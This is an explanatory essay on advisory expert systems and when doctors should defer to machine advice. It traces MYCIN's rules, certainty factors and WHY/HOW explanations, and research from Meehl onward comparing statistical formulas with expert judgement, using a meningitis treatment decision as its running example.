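# Advisory expert systems: knowledge, judgement and deference to machine advice

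## What an advisory system is, and what it means to defer to one

An advisory system is a computer system that gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. An expert system, in the original sense, is a program that applies a store of specialist knowledge to a particular case. Early expert systems held that knowledge as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University developed the best-known of these, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. Statistical models and, more recently, language models such as ChatGPT have done similar work. All of these systems raise the same practical difficulty, which is that the person has to decide even though the machine's answer may be better than their own.

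Suppose a man of 72 arrives at a hospital with fever, headache, a stiff neck and confusion. The doctor fears bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. NICE, which advises the health service in England, treats those four signs together as grounds for strong suspicion and says antibiotics should start within an hour of arrival (*Meningitis (bacterial) and meningococcal disease*, 2024). But growing and identifying the organism usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book about the MYCIN program. Faster molecular tests now exist, but the World Health Organization's meningitis guidelines (WHO, 2025) still advise doctors not to let a delay in testing hold up treatment. So the doctor has to choose a drug before she knows what is causing the illness.

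### The parts of an expert system

A classic expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them to the case. The doctor enters findings and reads the advice through a user interface, which may also show how the program reached its conclusion.

Two made-up rules, with medical content from WHO's guidelines, show the engine at work:

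- Rule 1: if the patient is over 60, then infection with the bacterium *Listeria* is a risk.
- Rule 2: if the doctor suspects bacterial meningitis and *Listeria* is a risk, then add ampicillin to the first antibiotic.

The engine starts from a goal, which here is to decide whether the patient needs ampicillin. Rule 2 can decide this but needs an answer about *Listeria*, which Rule 1 can supply if the patient's age is known. No rule yields an age, so the program prompts the doctor for it. The doctor types 72, both rules apply, and the recommendation appears. Programmers call this backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from the data already entered and derives whatever conclusions follow. The advantage of backward chaining is that the doctor gets only questions relevant to the goal.

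Because the rules are separate from the engine, a specialist can correct a rule without rewriting the program. A specialist can also trace a mistake to its source. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues tested DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, and traced several of its misses to particular entries in its knowledge base. In one case of a torn aorta, the program had counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis, a weight that can be changed directly.

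A learned system has no such list of rules. Its makers typically give a learning program many past cases with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts a mathematical function until it maps the findings in a case to a class or a probability, such as the chance that an infection is bacterial. Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) point out in *What does it mean to provide decision support* that this assumes such a function exists regardless of the decision-maker and the context.

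Language models are even further from the classic design. They generate text in response to whatever text they receive, so a doctor can paste in a whole case history, whereas a user of DXplain has to pick each finding from a fixed vocabulary. However, Feldman and colleagues note that the same input can produce different answers and that some answers contain invented facts. Many learned systems, including language models, are also opaque, meaning the user cannot follow or check the steps from input to output. A language model will give reasons on request, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation that led to the answer.

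### Four roles

Any of these designs can play several roles in the doctor's decision. The least ambitious is to serve as a reference work. The doctor looks up the first-choice drugs for suspected bacterial meningitis and finds ceftriaxone or cefotaxime. This is knowledge provision, which means supplying facts, probabilities or options that a person then uses to reach a verdict. The doctor still has to work out how the facts apply to her patient. For routine consultations, where doctors are already competent, Richard and colleagues favour something close to this role. They would give doctors the patient's data when they need it, without recommendations.

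*Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes a critic as a program that takes a physician's intended decision, along with the patient's data, and returns either agreement or an alternative. For example, if the doctor enters ceftriaxone alone for a patient over 60, the program displays a warning that people over that age should also get ampicillin or amoxicillin.

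A consultant program gives its advice before the user proposes a plan. In what van der Lei calls the consultation model, the program takes in data about the patient, asks the user questions and generates advice on diagnosis or treatment. Its rules may be exactly the same as the critic's, but the order of events matters a good deal for deference. The consultant's user may never form a plan of her own to compare with the machine's, whereas the critic's user always has one.

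A decider would order the ceftriaxone itself, without needing anyone's agreement, so it falls outside the definition of an advisory system. An advisory system can become a decider without any change to its software. In January 2026 the state of Utah agreed to let a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the scheme allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that human doctors were reviewing every order during the first phase and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The chatbot is still a consultant if the reviewing doctor can stop an order, but it becomes a decider if the review is removed.

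The user's habits matter too. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Seven could use a language model as they liked. For some tasks, the researchers asked the other five to write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. Without this procedure, clinicians mostly used the model as a lookup tool, scanning its answer for one confirming cue and moving on. Clinicians engaged more closely when they prompted it with a specialist's note. The evidence is thin, since the study was small and each arrangement had different people. But it suggests that a system capable of acting as a consultant can end up as a reference work because busy people use it that way.

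### Three meanings of "judgement"

A common objection to the more ambitious roles is that a machine may supply knowledge but should leave judgement to the doctor. In the broadest sense, judgement is reaching a verdict on a particular case. People who use the word in this debate tend to mean something narrower, though they differ on what.

Some people use "judgement" to mean a skill that nobody has managed to write down. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is dangerously ill before she can list her reasons. NICE leaves room for this: a doctor can strongly suspect bacterial meningitis on clinical assessment even when some of the four signs it lists are missing. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* uses the word in nearly the opposite way. The "judgmental knowledge" in its knowledge base had been stated by specialists and stored in the program. MYCIN's builders meant that medicine relies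 largely on rules of thumb, which often work but carry no guarantee. A sceptic and a builder could therefore agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it contained any judgement.

Others mean the weighing of values. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of bacterial meningitis at 10 per cent. That figure does not tell her what to do. She also needs a view of how bad it would be to leave a real case untreated, compared with giving antibiotics to someone who does not need them. Write *p* for the probability of the disease, *H* for the harm of missing it and *h* for the harm of needless treatment. On the simplifying assumption that treatment works, treating does less expected harm when

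*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent, and she should treat. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, about 17 per cent, and she should not, even though the medical facts are the same.

Guidelines already include weighings of this kind. WHO gives ceftriaxone or cefotaxime a strong rating, for example, while grading the certainty of the evidence as very low. A strong rating means that the panel was confident that the benefits of following the advice outweigh the harms, and weak evidence may be enough for that when the alternative is untreated meningitis. A doctor who consults such a guideline for facts therefore also gets the panel's weighing of benefits and harms.

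The remaining meaning is answering for the verdict, which involves justifying it to the family or a licensing board and taking the blame if it was wrong. NICE states that this responsibility stays with the professional. Its recommendations are not mandatory, and they do "not override the responsibility to make decisions appropriate to the circumstances" of the individual.

A system may do one of these things and not another. A learned system might pick out bacterial cases from patterns that no doctor has ever put into words, which is about as close as a machine could come to uncodified skill, yet output only a probability and leave the harms unweighed. A rule-based program built on WHO's guidelines includes the panel's weighing of harms but has nothing like a clinician's skill at the bedside. Neither system can be called before a licensing board to answer for its verdict. A doctor who signs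 whatever the screen shows will have to answer for the verdict, but has exercised no skill and weighed nothing. Anyone who claims that computers cannot exercise judgement needs to say which meaning they intend, since an argument that works for one may not work for the others.

### Deference

To defer to a source is to adopt or act on its verdict because the source gave it, including when one's own view differs. If the doctor had already settled on ceftriaxone when the program recommended it, she agrees with the program but does not defer to it. If the display reminds her about *Listeria* and she adds ampicillin for that reason, she is persuaded by the reason itself and is not deferring. She defers if she adds ampicillin because the program recommended it, perhaps while privately doubting that the patient needs it. If she decides to go against the recommendation, she overrides it.

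A person can act on advice without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. Suppose the doctor thinks a virus is to blame and puts the chance of a bacterial cause at 3 per cent. The program diagnoses bacterial meningitis, and she raises her estimate to 10 per cent. She still thinks the diagnosis is very probably wrong, but she now treats the patient because her threshold for treatment is 5 per cent. She may also fully accept the program's advice that ceftriaxone is the best drug against the likely organisms, but withhold it because the patient once had a life-threatening reaction to a related antibiotic. An experiment that records only what people did with a machine's advice may therefore be poor evidence of what they believed.

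How much deference a recommendation deserves depends first on how reliable its source is, meaning how often the source is right on a stated kind of question. On 36 difficult cases, with laboratory results included, DXplain's list of 25 possible diagnoses contained the right one 26 times, or 72 per cent. It placed the right diagnosis among the first five in only 14 of those cases, so its reliability depends on whether the question is about the whole list or the top of it. Two language models from early 2024, since replaced by newer ones, listed the right diagnosis in 23 and 21 cases. The differences were not statistically significant with so few cases, and DXplain's own laboratory ran the comparison.

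Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that 82 per cent of the *E. coli* bacteria isolated at Stanford Hospital were sensitive to the antibiotic gentamicin. A program that states 82 per cent confidence in gentamicin against *E. coli* is well calibrated if the drug works on about 82 of the next 100 samples. If resistance has spread and the drug works on only 60, the program is overconfident. Good calibration is worth having, but a program can achieve it without distinguishing between patients. A program that gave every feverish patient the ward's average chance of meningitis would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help doctors judge which patients are more likely to have the disease.

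A defeater is information that removes or weakens the reason to trust a source in a particular case. Suppose a clerk has entered the patient's age as 27 instead of 72, so the program recommends ceftriaxone alone. The program is still as reliable in general, but the doctor can see that the patient is much older than 27 and has good reason to disregard this recommendation. A defeater may also concern a system's scope. NICE's guideline excludes people with immunodeficiency, so a doctor treating such a patient would have little reason to defer to a program that relied on it. It is much harder to say whether the doctor's own contrary opinion is also a defeater, and philosophers who write about epistemic authority (a source much better placed than oneself to reach the truth in some domain) disagree about it.

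When a program warns of meningitis and the doctor disagrees, the choice is fairly easy, because missing the disease is so much worse than treating it needlessly that even a mediocre source's warning is worth acting on. The choice is harder when the program advises against treatment. Another patient has fever and a headache but no stiff neck, and something about him worries the doctor. A program with a better record than hers on such patients diagnoses a viral infection and recommends against antibiotics. She looks for a defeater (a reason not to rely on the program in this case) and finds none. If she overrides the program, she is relying on the weaker record. But deferring means setting aside what she noticed at the bedside, some of which never reached the program, and taking responsibility for a diagnosis she does not believe. When is a person right to follow the machine against his or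 her own view?

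## Statistical formulas against expert judgement, from 1954

One way to compare an expert with a formula is to collect predictions from both for the same people, wait for the outcomes, and count which was right more often. Psychologists and sociologists were doing this well before computers could give advice. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist and psychotherapist at the University of Minnesota, gathered their results in a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In these studies a clerk usually calculated the formula's predictions, but the experts who did worse than the formula raised most of the objections that doctors would later raise against computers.

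### What Meehl compared

Meehl's two methods differ in how they turn data into a prediction. In clinical prediction, a person looks over the information and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, which Meehl also called actuarial, a fixed rule produces the prediction, so everyone who applies it to the same case gets the same answer. The distinction doesn't depend on the kind of data. An interviewer's impression can go into a formula if it is expressed as a number, and a test score becomes part of a clinical prediction when a psychologist weighs it in her head.

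The usual rule is a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. A statistician normally finds the weights by regression, which picks the ones that best fit past cases with known outcomes.

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of several studies, including one by Theodore Sarbin of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted the students' first-term grades from their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test, using weights from an earlier group of students. University counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, made their own predictions using the same two numbers, several more test scores, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview with the student. Sarbin then calculated the correlation between each set of predictions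 and the real grades, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. For men, the correlation was 0.45 for the clerk and 0.35 for the counsellors. For women, it was 0.70 for the clerk and 0.69 for the counsellors. Neither difference was significant, so the counsellors' extra information gave them no measurable advantage.

Ernest Burgess's study of 1,000 parole cases in Illinois is harder to interpret. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many favoured success on parole. When the count predicted success, it was right 76 per cent of the time, less often than two prison psychiatrists (85 and 80 per cent). When it predicted failure, it was right 69 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. Meehl favoured the count, partly because the psychiatrists had been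 free to call difficult cases "doubtful" and leave them out. But a parole board that cared only about avoiding bad releases might have preferred the psychiatrists, while one that worried about holding people who would have done well should have preferred the count. The board would also have had to decide whether to use the nationality of the prisoner's father, which was one of Burgess's 21 facts.

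Meehl had 16 to 20 relevant comparisons, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinical ones or better. A fair number were only about as good, and Meehl was careful about what he concluded. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. Often nobody knew how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested a formula on the same cases they had used to fit it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Meehl never concluded that clinicians were useless. In *Wanted—a Good Cookbook* (1956), he credited them with abilities of their own, but did not expect those abilities to show in straightforward prediction.

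### A model of the judge

One explanation for why a trained person with more information would fail to beat a clerk came from an experiment in which psychologists competed against formulas built from their own judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had already received a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and had filled in the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that produces scores on 11 scales. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern rather than added up, so it should have suited the experts.

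Goldberg fitted a linear model for each psychologist, predicting their ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' true diagnoses to fit the models, so they could only imitate the psychologists. Even so, 25 of the 29 models tracked the true diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate than the psychologists.

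The explanation lies in an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best linear model predicts the true diagnoses, and *Rₛ* is how well a linear model predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is how closely those two models agree. *C* is how closely the part of the judge's ratings that the linear models leave unexplained matches the unexplained part of the diagnoses. If a psychologist could see real patterns that no weighted sum captures, *C* would be high.

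For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *Rₑ* was 0.46, *Rₛ* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The model of the judge has an accuracy of *G* × *Rₑ*, which is 0.31. The judge's own accuracy starts from the same 0.31, but multiplying by 0.77 lowers it to 0.24, because the judge's ratings don't always follow their usual policy. The second half of the equation adds about 0.05, for a total of 0.29. (Goldberg's measured average was 0.28; the small gap comes from rounding and averaging.) So the psychologists seem to have had a little skill that can't be written down as a list of weights, but it added less accuracy than the roughly 0.07 they lost through the inconsistency that came with it.

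Goldberg attributed the inconsistency to boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction, which lead people to judge the same case differently on different days. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model, and a model of that average was no more accurate. This supports his explanation, because averaging had already cancelled most of the random variation and left little for a model to remove.

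But inconsistency explains only a small part of the experts' disadvantage. A formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, far above 0.28 for the typical judge and 0.31 for the typical model of a judge. Such a model applies the judge's weights consistently, including the wrong ones. Most of the gap arose because the psychologists gave the wrong weights to the scores they had.

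### Equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that simply adding and subtracting scores, without weighting them, works surprisingly often. Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to give the best possible prediction, and "improper" if they are set some other way, such as by intuition, by imitating a judge as Goldberg did, or by making them all equal.

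Dawes's main example was the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where teaching staff had rated 111 graduate students some time after admission. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from an entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Predictions using fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the staff ratings when tested on students not used in the fitting. Putting the three measures on a common scale and weighting them equally raised the correlation to 0.48. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19.

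The committee's figure is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use. It may also be too low, because all of them had been admitted, and leaving out the applicants the committee judged worst tends to lower a correlation. The result about equal weights doesn't depend on the committee, and it has a good explanation. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the cases used to fit them, and Dawes estimated that a statistician needs 15 or 20 cases for every predictor before fitted weights reliably beat equal ones. Also, when several predictors overlap and none is very strong, changing the weights hardly affects accuracy. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, call this the flat maximum principle.

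Experts do badly even though the weights matter so little, because they have to combine measures that have no common unit. Dawes gives the example of an admissions officer comparing an applicant who has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Without knowing how widely each measure varies and how well it predicts success, the officer is guessing, and may guess differently for the next pair.

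According to Dawes, people are good at choosing what to look at and describing it accurately. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They recorded features of each sample and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression model that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. The model depended on people who knew how to read a biopsy. If judgement means uncodified skill, Einhorn's doctors used it successfully to identify the features, but it failed when they combined those features into an overall rating.

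Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models beat the judges they imitate. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time on average, and the models of them 72 per cent. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some heavily skewed financial ratios, and 72 per cent of the models then beat their officers. A formula can evidently do worse than an expert because someone prepared its inputs carelessly.

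Poor feedback helps to explain why experts don't correct their weights with experience. Bishop and Trout point out that people who hire or admit candidates never see what would have happened if they had decided differently. When an interviewer rejects an applicant who would have been excellent, the applicant goes elsewhere and the interviewer stays confident. Regression weights, by contrast, are calculated directly from recorded outcomes.

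### The record by 2000

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. A preface to a later edition of Meehl's book puts the clinicians' figure at "not more than 5 percent". In about half of the studies, neither had a clear lead.

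These figures support a more modest claim than people often draw from them. An expert who ignores a tested formula will quite often do no worse. But the expert seldom does much better, which makes the evidence hard to dismiss, especially since a formula takes almost no effort to apply.

Averages also hide differences between places. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the accuracy of the five-score formula ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 across them. At the clinic where it did worst, the best of the 29 psychologists beat it with 0.34. Nobody could have known beforehand which psychologist that would be, because the best judge changed from clinic to clinic. Still, a hospital that adopts a formula because of its record elsewhere takes a risk until someone checks it on local patients.

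### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night from facts such as age, academic subject and introversion. For Professor X, it gives a 90 per cent chance of going tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that Professor X has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon that estimate.

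The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and none turned up among the people the sociologist studied. The broken leg is a defeater, in the sense used earlier, and the sociologist can recognise it without data on cinema visits by people with broken legs, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to go anywhere. Adding a term for broken legs would not solve the general problem, because countless other rare events might keep someone at home.

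The broken-leg example is persuasive because anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and almost everyone agrees about what follows. A doctor's feeling that a patient "doesn't look right" may also reflect a fact that justifies overriding the formula, or it may be the kind of variation that made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate than their own models, and the doctor can find it difficult to tell which.

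Some arithmetic shows how good an expert has to be at telling them apart. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. An expert reviews all of them and overrides 100. As there are only two possible answers, each override corrects a mistake if the formula was wrong and creates one if the formula was right. If the formula was wrong in *w* of those 100 cases, the number of correct answers becomes

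800 + *w* − (100 − *w*) = 700 + 2*w*

This is more than 800 only if *w* is more than 50. Overriding at random would catch about 20 errors, since the formula is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the total would fall to 740. If the expert has real insight and picks cases in which the formula is wrong 40 per cent of the time, twice its usual rate, the total is still only 780. To improve on the formula, the expert has to pick cases in which it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual. With a formula that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would have to be wrong more than ten times as often as usual in those cases.

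Overriding a formula can therefore be a mistake even when the expert is right that it is less trustworthy than usual in that case.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they were not equally bad for the patient with a fever, a headache and no stiff neck. Suppose the program has diagnosed a viral infection in 1,000 such patients and 20 of them actually have bacterial meningitis. The doctor overrides the program for 100 patients and gives them antibiotics. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless course of treatment, she does more good than harm as long as at least five of the 100 have meningitis. Missing those five cases would have been as bad as giving 100 needless courses, and she has given only 95. She still has to pick patients for whom the program is wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of the usual 2. But she can be right to override the program even if she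 is mistaken about 95 of the 100 patients, although a count of correct diagnoses would make her look much worse than the program.

### Should people simply follow the formula?

Bishop and Trout think people should override a formula only in very unusual circumstances. Their case rests on what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, which holds that formulas are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more so, when both use the same evidence. They accept that some cases, known as "broken legs", do justify an override, but they object that experts who are allowed to override find far more of these cases than there are, and end up less accurate than if they had left the formula alone. There was already tentative evidence of this in one of Meehl's studies. According to an account that Pollock reproduces, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and those who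 knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the result was of borderline significance. Later experimenters studied in much more detail how people respond to such advice.

Many experts accept that a formula is more accurate than they are over many cases, but deny that this tells them what to believe about a particular patient. Bishop and Trout trace the worry to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who asked how the fact that 99 of 100 cards are red can bear on the colour of the next one. They blame the experts' resistance on overconfidence. In one experiment they cite, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were right only 73 per cent of the time. It is also hard to see how "this case is different" could work as a policy. Every patient is a particular patient, so a doctor who overrides the formula for that reason will override it every time and be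 less accurate overall.

Bishop and Trout also reject the view, held by many philosophers, that a belief is justified only if the believer can grasp the reasons for it. They argue that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of being right, and that good reasoning depends much more on using reliable methods. On their view, a doctor can be fully justified in following a formula she cannot explain. Other philosophers later developed the appeal to track records into a general argument about how much weight to give machine advice.

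One objection is that the Golden Rule applies only when the formula and the expert have the same evidence, and a doctor at the bedside usually has more. Bishop and Trout partly answer this by saying that almost any observation can go into a formula once someone has put a number on it. They mention a formula for predicting the success of electroshock therapy that includes a clinician's rating of the patient's insight into the illness. More information also doesn't always help experts. Sarbin's counsellors had much more than the clerk, and Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

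But even where the clinicians had extra material, the researchers had usually chosen it in advance. The psychologists in Goldberg's study could not ask a patient another question, order a test or look again the next morning. A working doctor does all of these, choosing each step according to what she has just learned. She may be good at deciding which findings to gather even if she combines a fixed set of them badly.

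The studies also needed an agreed outcome to predict, and this was often itself somebody's opinion. Goldberg's patients counted as psychotic because clinicians had diagnosed them as such, and Dawes's students counted as successful because their teachers rated them highly. The psychologist Robert Holt objected that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgement compared with understanding. Dawes answered that someone who understands a patient ought to be able to predict something about him, which seems a fair but limited reply. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, state the Golden Rule more narrowly, as a rule for "problems of social prediction". Choosing which outcome to predict is a different kind of problem. An equation may forecast grades better than any counsellor in Minnesota, but the university would still have to decide whether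 to admit students on the basis of their predicted grades.

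## MYCIN, the consultant that explained its advice, 1972 to 1984

The Stanford group that began building MYCIN in 1972 asked specialists to state, as if-then rules, how they worked out what was infecting a patient and which drugs to give. A statistician fitting a prediction formula would have needed many past cases with known outcomes instead. Goldberg's psychologists had also supplied the material for a model, but only by producing ratings for him to analyse. Because MYCIN's specialists put their reasoning into words, the program could show that reasoning to the doctor who wanted advice.

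MYCIN first covered blood infections and later also covered meningitis. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe (1976) described an early version, with 200 rules, that he had developed for his doctorate. By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules.

### From a goal to a question

Every consultation started from one rule, RULE092. The rule was roughly that if the patient had an organism that needed treatment, and the program had also considered organisms that the laboratory had not found, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. Otherwise, it should report that the patient needed no treatment.

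To apply this rule, MYCIN had to establish whether any organism needed treatment. Under another rule, an organism needed treatment if it was causing significant disease. Five more rules dealt with significance, and one counted an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where a sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor. This is the backward chaining described earlier, repeated through many layers of rules.

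When MYCIN needed a laboratory result, such as the name of an organism, it asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. A doctor who already had the report would not want to watch a program deduce it. MYCIN tried its rules first when it needed to decide whether an organism was just a contaminant, because a doctor has to infer that too.

RULE037 is typical of the rules that identified organisms. It applies if

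- nobody yet knows for certain what the organism is,
- the organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain turns it pink rather than purple),
- it is rod-shaped, and
- it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in the presence of oxygen.

The rule then concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

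### Certainty factors

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that a specialist attached to the rule. A factor of +1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means it is ruled out, and 0 means there is either no evidence or evenly balanced evidence.

Doctors could express doubt about their own answers in the same way. Suppose a doctor is sure about the stain, but gives "rod-shaped" a certainty of 0.8 and "aerobic" only 0.6. MYCIN takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as the certainty that all the rule's conditions hold, and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty of 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would not have applied the rule.

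Often several rules supported the same conclusion. If one gave it a certainty of *X* and another a certainty of *Y*, both positive, MYCIN combined them as

*X* + *Y* × (1 − *X*)

With two rules at 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.2 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and the total can never exceed 1.

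It is tempting to read the result as a 90 per cent chance, but that would be a mistake. MYCIN's builders looked back on the project in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book about it. They had asked specialists how much *more* strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew the evidence. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, the nearest equivalent in probabilities is

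(*P*(*h* | *e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*))

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and *P*(*h* | *e*) is its probability afterwards. Evidence that raises a probability from 10 to 55 per cent has a factor of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to certainty. So does evidence that raises a probability from 60 to 80 per cent. A doctor who sees only the 0.5 can't tell which of these she is looking at.

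The method for combining factors doesn't fit this definition either. If an organism has a 10 per cent chance of being present, evidence with a factor of 0.8 alone would raise that to 82 per cent, and evidence with a factor of 0.5 alone would raise it to 55 per cent. If the two findings are independent of each other, both in patients with the organism and in patients without it, the chance given both is 98 per cent under probability theory. MYCIN's combined factor of 0.9 corresponds to only 91 per cent. The computer scientist David Heckerman showed the general inconsistency in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985). The factors could be redefined to remove it, but Heckerman found that the method would still rest on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, including this kind of independence. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*,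 later recommended a different representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

The builders eventually conceded that the specialists' numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the harm of being wrong, which matters more to anyone who has to act on the advice. When MYCIN recommended treating for *Streptococcus*, the number behind the recommendation reflected both how likely the organism was and how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The meningitis decision discussed earlier kept the probability *p* separate from the harms *H* and *h*, but MYCIN's specialists had combined all three into one number. If judgement means weighing values, MYCIN's rules contained a good deal of it, but a doctor couldn't separate it from the bacteriology.

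None of this did much damage to the advice. When two of the researchers varied the certainty factors over a wide range, MYCIN's recommendations hardly changed. This resembles Dawes's finding with equal weights that choosing what to look at matters more than the exact weight each item gets. MYCIN also only had to separate the likely organisms from the unlikely ones and find drugs that covered the likely group. The numbers were much less useful for ranking organisms within that group, because enough weak rules pointing to the same conclusion push its certainty towards 1. For example, 13 rules at 0.3 each are enough to reach 0.99.

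### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in LISP, the programming language they were using. The group realised that an English version would tell a doctor at least part of the reason why MYCIN was asking a question. Randall Davis, another member of the project, then developed the commands WHY and HOW.

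The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows MYCIN at work on the case of a 34-year-old man with meningitis. He was a real patient at Stanford, although MYCIN played no part in his treatment. The program's 35th question was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply and marked the conditions it had already established: the man had bacterial meningitis, the stain had shown no organisms, he had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, there would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.75) and weaker evidence for several other bacteria.

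The user then asked how MYCIN had concluded that the infection was bacterial, by typing HOW and the number of that condition, and MYCIN listed the seven rules behind the conclusion. When the user typed HOW to ask about the condition that the patient was more than ten days old, MYCIN replied that the user had given the patient's age as 34 in answer to question 2.

If the user repeated WHY, MYCIN moved its explanation up towards the goal. When it asked whether the man had serious burns, the first WHY produced a rule connecting burns with the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. The second produced the goal rule, which needed a list of likely organisms to choose a treatment. MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of the rules it tried, so its explanations described steps it had actually taken. A language model's account of its own reasons is not guaranteed to do so, and explanations of learned systems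 raise difficulties that philosophers took up much later.

MYCIN finally recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from the man's weight. The user rejected ampicillin and asked for the next best plan. MYCIN replaced it with penicillin, compared the two plans and rated them equivalent.

The builders had in mind the way doctors already consult specialists by phone. The doctor answers some questions, asks some of her own, and then decides what to do. They assumed doctors would not consult a program they had to treat as "an unexaminable source of expertise". Part of their reason was that the doctor remains legally and morally responsible for the prescription, so she has to understand the advice well enough to answer for it. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) added that explanations let users learn from the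 program and let specialists find rules that need correcting.

An explanation can help a doctor in two ways. It may reveal a defeater. If she has mistakenly typed that the infection began in hospital, WHY and HOW give her a good chance of noticing. It may also persuade her. If she sees that MYCIN lists *E. coli* as a possible cause because the patient caught meningitis in hospital, and she knows enough to agree, she is no longer deferring to the program.

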